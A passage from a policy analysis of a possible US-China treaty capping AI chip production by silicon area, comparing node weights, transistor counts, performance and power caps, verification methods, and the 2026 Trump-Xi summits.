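The rest of China's nuclear record is less encouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, far more than China has. Joining on equal terms would have let China build up substantially, but Beijing did not want to join. The obvious explanation is that joining would have meant declaring and exposing a small arsenal. An area cap would likewise require China to declare its chips, including smuggled ones.

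China does not seek nuclear parity. Its stated policy is to keep its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", because a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack are enough to deter one. If Beijing thought about compute the same way, it might tolerate a fourfold deficit. The white paper's statement that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" points in that direction. But no Chinese official has publicly said how much compute would be sufficient, and compute is also useful for economic growth in a way that warheads are not. China was also able to stay out of nuclear treaties while the United States and Russia limited each other. A chip treaty without China would be pointless for Washington, so Beijing would have more bargaining power than it did in nuclear talks.

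### Chinese scholars on limits

Chinese scholars mostly want narrower agreements. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, collects their views from around the time of the May 2026 summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither proposed limits on chips. Xiao (2026) was still arguing for practical cooperation alongside competition in September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

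Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most useful of the three because she sets conditions. She would base cooperation on reciprocity, and said that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A jointly written area cap could meet that condition more easily than a limit in TPP. But she also wanted to limit cooperation to a few high-risk areas, and warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI and cloud services. An area cap would conflict with this because it has to count chips in commercial use.

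In their May article, the Fudan scholars also draw on an American analysis, according to which the two countries need channels for crises and incidents even if they will not accept hard limits on capability. None of these writers speaks for the government, but if Beijing's policy circles supported compute limits, at least some of them would probably mention it.

### The three summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time.

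At their summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the leaders of the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a few days later. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed on shared guardrails for the most powerful models, despite continuing disputes over chip exports and access to computing. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep such models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026), Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not yet issued a parallel statement.

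In Washington on 24 September, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on what they would now call "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed to a channel for handling incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Before the talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. That stated worry did not extend to the size of the American chip stock.

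In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). As an example, Bessent said afterwards that both leaders accepted that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

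None of these accounts reports discussion of a limit on either country's compute, chips or silicon. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Asia Society expects a process lasting at least one to two years that produces expert channels and small confidence-building measures, and thinks a single arms-control treaty is unlikely.

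Asia Society says this is because neither government has an institution with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. An area cap would partly avoid this problem, since counting silicon takes factory inspectors and customs officers rather than experts on AI models. Hardware limits in general have this practical advantage, and an area cap is among the simplest.

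### What Washington would accept

The leading state also has to accept the unit, and in 2026 the American government was further from accepting any cap than the Chinese government was. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Trump arrived at the September summit arguing for unrestricted development to preserve the American lead, while Xi showed some openness to boundaries. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological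 lead.

Even Americans who favor talks mostly oppose using them for this kind of bargain. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), proposes that technical experts share methods for testing models, and rejects any exchange of concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who has argued for tighter chip controls, goes further. The commentary quotes him as wanting agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", but giving up 85 percent of Nvidia's silicon would be more than a modest constraint.

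If an American government did want a cap, equal area would be easier to defend at home than equal compute. The SCALE Act would make it American policy to prevent parity, which equal compute would establish. Equal area would keep the United States well ahead in compute and would also meet Senator Jackson's old demand that the country never accept a lower number than its rival. A president could tell the Senate that the treaty preserves the American lead, while Xi could tell the Chinese public that both countries had accepted the same limit.

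There is some precedent for both sides interpreting one agreement differently. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed stability and meant different things by it. Such ambiguity is harder to sustain with numbers. Anyone can look up the two chips' speeds and areas and calculate each chip's speed per unit of area, and critics of SALT II had little trouble attacking equal totals that concealed unequal forces.

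The size of the cap might be easier to agree on than the unit used to measure it. Under a cap of about 10 billion mm² a year, neither Nvidia nor Huawei would have to cut anything at first, and China would have room to expand. Both governments might readily sign such a cap, but it would do little to slow AI.

The harder disagreement is over export controls. China would have good reason to demand some relief from them in exchange for a limit on volume, because the controls are a large part of why its chips provide less computing power per unit of area. MacCarthy and Schonander want the controls kept out of the AI talks altogether, as does McGuire. As long as Washington holds to that position, accepting equal area would limit how many chips China could build without helping it improve them.

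## Can the unit be corrected for the node and still be acceptable?

A treaty could adjust for the gap between SMIC's silicon and TSMC's in several ways. To compare them, suppose the laggard is allowed 1 billion mm² of logic and uses it all for Ascend 950s made on SMIC's N+3 process. That makes 1.25 million chips, or 0.65 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits. The leader uses its allowance for Rubins made on TSMC's N3P process, which give it the most compute for the area. With the same 1 billion mm², it would have 625,000 Rubins, or 5.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 8.5 times the laggard's total.

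| Rule | Leader's area (billion mm²) | Laggard's area (billion mm²) | Leader's compute (million H100-equivalents) | Laggard's compute (million H100-equivalents) | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain equal area | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.65 | 8.5× |
| Area with a node weight of 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 | 4.2× |
| Equal transistor count | 0.5–0.7 | 1 | 2.8–3.9 | 0.65 | 4.2–6× |
| Equal total TPP | 0.12 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | none |
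| Openly unequal areas, 5:3 for the laggard | 0.6 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 5.1× |
| Equal area plus a limit of 2 million H100-equivalents | 0.36 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 3.1× |

Every rule here changes only the leader's holdings. Negotiators could instead keep the leader at 1 billion mm² and raise the laggard's allowance to 2 billion mm² under the node weight or 8.5 billion under equal TPP. The allowed ratios would be the same, but Huawei lacks the memory to use much more than the 1.43 billion mm² it makes now, so for some years the actual gap would stay wider than those ratios imply.

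### Weighting area by node

A node weight converts area made on one process into an equivalent area on another. N3P fits about 224 million transistors in a square millimetre and N+3 about 113 million, so each square millimetre of N3P would count as about two of N+3. The leader could then have 0.5 billion mm² of Rubin chips.

That halves the lead but leaves it above fourfold, because chip design accounts for most of the rest. With the older B300, the weight would be only 1.2 and the lead 1.8-fold. The leader would still choose Rubin, which supplies more than twice the compute per weighted square millimetre.

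Negotiators who wanted to remove the whole gap could base the weight on performance, which would make it 8.5. The rule would then be:

leader's area × (leader's TPP per mm² ÷ laggard's TPP per mm²) ≤ cap

Multiplying both sides by the laggard's TPP per mm² gives:

leader's total TPP ≤ cap × laggard's TPP per mm²

Weighting each chip's area by its performance per unit area would turn the area cap into a cap on total processing performance (TPP). Inspectors would then have to know how fast every chip runs, which an area cap was meant to avoid. A treaty could instead fix one performance weight for each node for a few years, so that designers kept the benefit of any improvement until the next revision. Companies would then have a reason to hold back their fastest designs until just after the revision.

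A density weight would also penalize the lagging state for improving its process. If SMIC moved the Ascend to its N+4 process, at 137 million transistors per square millimetre, the new silicon would have a weight of 1.2 and China's allowance would shrink to 0.82 billion mm². If chip designs stayed the same, China would gain no compute from the better process.

American law already weights silicon area by node. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of its process. They must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-center chip unless a trusted designer vouches for it or the finished package falls below a threshold, initially 30 billion transistors. That many transistors take up 265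 mm² on N+3 or 134 mm² on N3P.

The bureau adds up all the advanced dies in a package because a customer could otherwise order dies just under the threshold and have another company join them. A national total doesn't have this weakness, since splitting a chip into smaller dies doesn't change the sum.

### Where the weights could become a dispute

The two governments would need to calculate density the same way. TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess* urges every chip maker to publish the figure given by the standard cell-based formula. Companies have disagreed about this formula. *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017) reports that when Intel challenged its rivals to adopt it in 2017, the formula gave Intel's coming 10-nanometre process 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice Intel's estimate for TSMC and Samsung. Two weeks later, *Foundries Need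 Clear Benchmarks* (Merritt, 2017) called the metric "somewhat self-serving" and said the other foundries had responded with silence.

The formula also leaves open which density figure to use. For TSMC's N5, the industry's old figure of 170 million transistors per square millimetre gives a weight of 1.5 against N+3, while the measured figure of 137.6 million gives 1.2. If the United States argued that Nvidia uses N5's larger, faster cells, at 92 million, the weight would fall to 0.8. The leader would then be allowed 1.2 billion mm² of silicon, more than the laggard, even though the leader's chips are faster.

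Rubin's weight is just as contestable. American negotiators could point out that on-chip memory and analog circuits barely shrink, which would bring the weight down to about 1.3. Chinese negotiators could say that the 950 comes from SMIC's older N+2 process, which would raise it to 2.4. The leader's allowance could range from 0.42 to 0.77 billion mm², depending on who won these arguments.

Each weight applies to a particular process, so inspectors must establish which process made each die. The foundry knows, but outsiders often don't, as the dispute over the 910C's dies shows. Even lists of the processes a company offers are unreliable. The OECD found that one commercial database left out 4, 5 and 7-nanometre processes that Samsung advertised, while another listed a 10-nanometre process missing from Samsung's website.

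Inspectors could check declarations by opening a random sample of chips and measuring them under an electron microscope. If 5 percent of the chips in a shipment were mislabeled, opening 59 would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. This is affordable, but it destroys the chips and shows the inspecting government how its rival builds them. SMIC would probably object more than TSMC, whose chips analysts have already taken apart many times.

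New processes appear every year or two, so the weights would need updating. The bureau's foundry rule sets its changes in advance, with the threshold for packages without high-bandwidth memory rising to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Fixed steps avoid a yearly negotiation, but they can turn out wrong. With annual updates, a mistaken figure would govern a full year of orders, and the chips sold that year would stay in use long after the correction. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) makes this argument about estimates of China's compute.

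Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let the parties change its compute thresholds after it takes effect. A treaty with node weights would need a similar provision, and each side would know in advance which revisions would help it, as the navies did with the cruiser yardstick.

### Counting transistors

A cap on transistors would be identical to a cap on node-weighted area, and would cause the same disputes, if inspectors estimated the count from density and area, as the American foundry rule does. It would only sound more physical. The laggard's billion mm² of N+3 could hold 113 quadrillion transistors, and the same number would fit in 0.5 billion mm² of N3P.

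The estimate can be far from the true count. Multiplying N5's measured density by the H100's die area gives 112 billion transistors, but the chip has 80 billion. The bureau warns foundries that the estimate may be "significantly higher" than the true count, and for borderline cases it allows a count from the design file, which holds the chip's full layout. A treaty that counted actual transistors would need that file for every chip, and no company would willingly show it to a rival government.

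Counting actual transistors would also favor the state that packed them more loosely. If Rubin reached only the same fraction of its process's maximum density as the H100 does, and the 950 reached all of N+3's, the leader could have 0.7 billion mm² and a sixfold lead. If both states packed their chips equally loosely, the lead would be 4.2-fold.

Designers would respond to a transistor cap by using fewer transistors, running them faster, and cutting on-chip memory, which uses many transistors and does no arithmetic. Nvidia could cut on-chip memory more easily because it can buy fast memory to put beside the die. Huawei cannot buy such memory, so the cap would probably hurt it more than the table suggests.

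### Capping total performance or power

A cap on total TPP most directly measures what governments care about, and it has the clearest precedent. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited many countries to an installed base of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. In the worked example, the laggard's 0.65 million H100-equivalents would be the limit for both sides, and the leader would reach it with 74,000 Rubins, about 3 percent of the compute Nvidia is making in 2026. This is the rule the laggard would gain the most from and Washington would be least likely to sign.

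TPP depends on how fast a chip can run, which is harder to check than its size. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts can stop a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even with the file. It also found that buyers misstate performance to get around export controls. Under a treaty, if a chip's maker had slowed it through software instead of permanently disabling circuits, a government could declare the chip at the H20's speed and later unlock it to the H200's.

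The choice of number format would be a second dispute. If the treaty rated each chip in the format that gives it the highest score, as American law does, Nvidia would have an incentive to remove the extra 4-bit hardware from its chips, and Huawei would have an incentive not to add any.

Inspectors could observe electric power more easily, since utilities already meter it. But a power cap also favors the side with more efficient chips. The laggard's 1.25 million chips would draw about 750 megawatts if all of them were 950PRs. On the same power, the leader could run 680,000 B300s, or 1.55 million H100-equivalents. Its advantage would be much larger with Rubin, for which Nvidia claims 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and no published study gives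 the rate of false alarms, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.

### Unequal areas without a formula

The two governments could also agree on unequal areas without stating the reasons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers in 1972. In this example, the lead in compute is 8.5 times the ratio of the leader's area to the laggard's. The lead is 5.1-fold if the laggard gets 5 units of area for every 3 of the leader's, and the same as under the node weight if the laggard gets twice the leader's area.

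Inspectors would need to know only area, and companies would find the rule no easier to evade than an equal cap. The drawback is that both publics would see the two numbers. Senators would ask why China is allowed more silicon than the United States, much as Henry Jackson asked about Soviet missiles, while Xi could point to the larger Chinese number.

Some Americans already think in terms of openly unequal totals, but for compute rather than silicon area. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead in compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest that export policy should aim for about 8 or 9 to 1. If the United States built only Rubins, an equal-area cap would give it 8.5 to 1 on new chips, about the ratio they recommend, under a treaty that the public understood as equal.

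Bargaining over ratios would still depend on guesses about the other side's industry. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If all were 910Cs, those estimates would equal 0.27 and 1.06 billion mm² of silicon. If the higher estimate were right, a government that based the laggard's allowance on the lower one would be asking the laggard to close most of its production.

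### Two limits at once

A double limit caps both area and compute, so each side reaches a different limit. Suppose each side is allowed 1 billion mm² and 2 million H100-equivalents. The leader reaches the compute limit with 226,000 Rubins, which use about a third of its allowed area. The laggard reaches the area limit with only 0.65 million H100-equivalents.

The leader would start with a threefold lead and could not extend it. The laggard could catch up by making denser chips, but not by making more of them. If Huawei doubled its performance density by 2028, as it might with a better process and better designs, the lead would fall to about 1.5-fold. Under a plain equal-area cap, the leader would also improve over those years, and the gap might not close at all.

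The area limit also caps how much the leader could gain by cheating on the compute limit. If the leader filled its 1 billion mm² with Rubins declared at reduced speed and later unlocked them, it would have 5.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million. Without an area limit, it could hide any amount of compute this way. Lowering the leader's area limit to 0.5 billion mm² would cut the maximum hidden compute from 3.5 million H100-equivalents to 0.8 million.

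START I also combined limits, because neither side trusted a single measure. With a double limit on chips, area inspections alone could catch the largest violations, and speed checks would supplement them. But it would still let China reach parity eventually, which for Washington is the worst feature of a TPP cap. Washington might accept a compute limit that rose each year, but negotiators would then have to agree on how fast.

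### What inspectors can learn without the design files

| Unit | What inspectors must establish | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Size and number of logic dies, including stacked layers | Move work to dies the treaty doesn't count |
| Node-weighted area | The same, plus the process that made each die | Choose the node with the most compute per weighted mm² |
| True transistor count | The chip's full layout | Use fewer, faster transistors |
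| Total TPP | Peak speed in each number format | Declare a slow chip and unlock it later |
| Power | Electricity use, and what it is for | Use more efficient chips or many small sites |

Inspectors can measure area and node with existing methods, and the remaining difficulty is access to the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved toward node and transistor count in 2025 because it considered them easier to verify than performance. It called the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry" and said that the foundry and the packaging company could together confirm the transistor count.

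Physical inspection would also work for counting finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start at once if they let inspectors into data centers to count chips and install cameras. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

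New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, which they consider feasible because so few factories can make AI chips. Two of the eight proposals they compare include caps on chip production. They find that between hundreds of thousands and millions of existing chips have no known owner. A million H100s would contain 0.81 billion mm² of silicon, most of one side's allowance in the example, so compliance with a cap on holdings would be uncertain in any unit.

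Inspectors must also decide which dies are AI chips. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, suggests recognizing them by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplication circuits. The memory test would probably miss Huawei's 950PR, so inspectors would have to look at the circuits, which are visible in photographs of an opened die.

Speed is the hardest property to confirm on chips already in use. An inspector can test a sample in a laboratory, but that doesn't show that the chips in a data center will stay at their declared speed. Ansari reports that the H100 already counts its operations, but that Nvidia built the counters for debugging and a determined government could tamper with them. Counters secure enough for a treaty would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate he cites, and another four years to spread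 widely. He argues that they only need to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Even on the fastest schedule, they would take more than five years to become widespread. If performance density kept growing by 30 percent a year, a square millimetre of Nvidia silicon would by then do at least four times as much work.

### The case for leaving area uncorrected

Unequal area caps can correct for the node as well as a node weight can, with fewer inspections. At the start of the treaty, weighting N3P area at 2 has exactly the same effect as giving the state with the less dense process twice the area, and unequal caps don't require anyone to prove which process made a die. The weight would be worth its extra inspections only if the density gap changed a lot during the treaty. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay at roughly twice the density of SMIC's through 2030, so a fixed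 ratio would stay about right.

If negotiators want to favor the state with less dense processes, they should change the totals and keep square millimetres as the unit. Everyone would see the concession, and nobody could reopen it each year by disputing a cell library.

The case for also leaving the totals equal depends on how much accuracy a correction would add. The defensible weights for Rubin run from 1.3 to 2.4, and the choice among them would reflect bargaining strength more than engineering. Even with the highest weight, the leader would have 3.5 times the laggard's compute. Plain area is a less accurate measure, but it applies equally to both governments, and each can calculate it without trusting the other's data.

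Beijing might still reasonably refuse an 8.5-fold deficit. Relief from export controls could then compensate it without adjusting the unit, so the two governments would not have to agree on what a square millimetre was worth.
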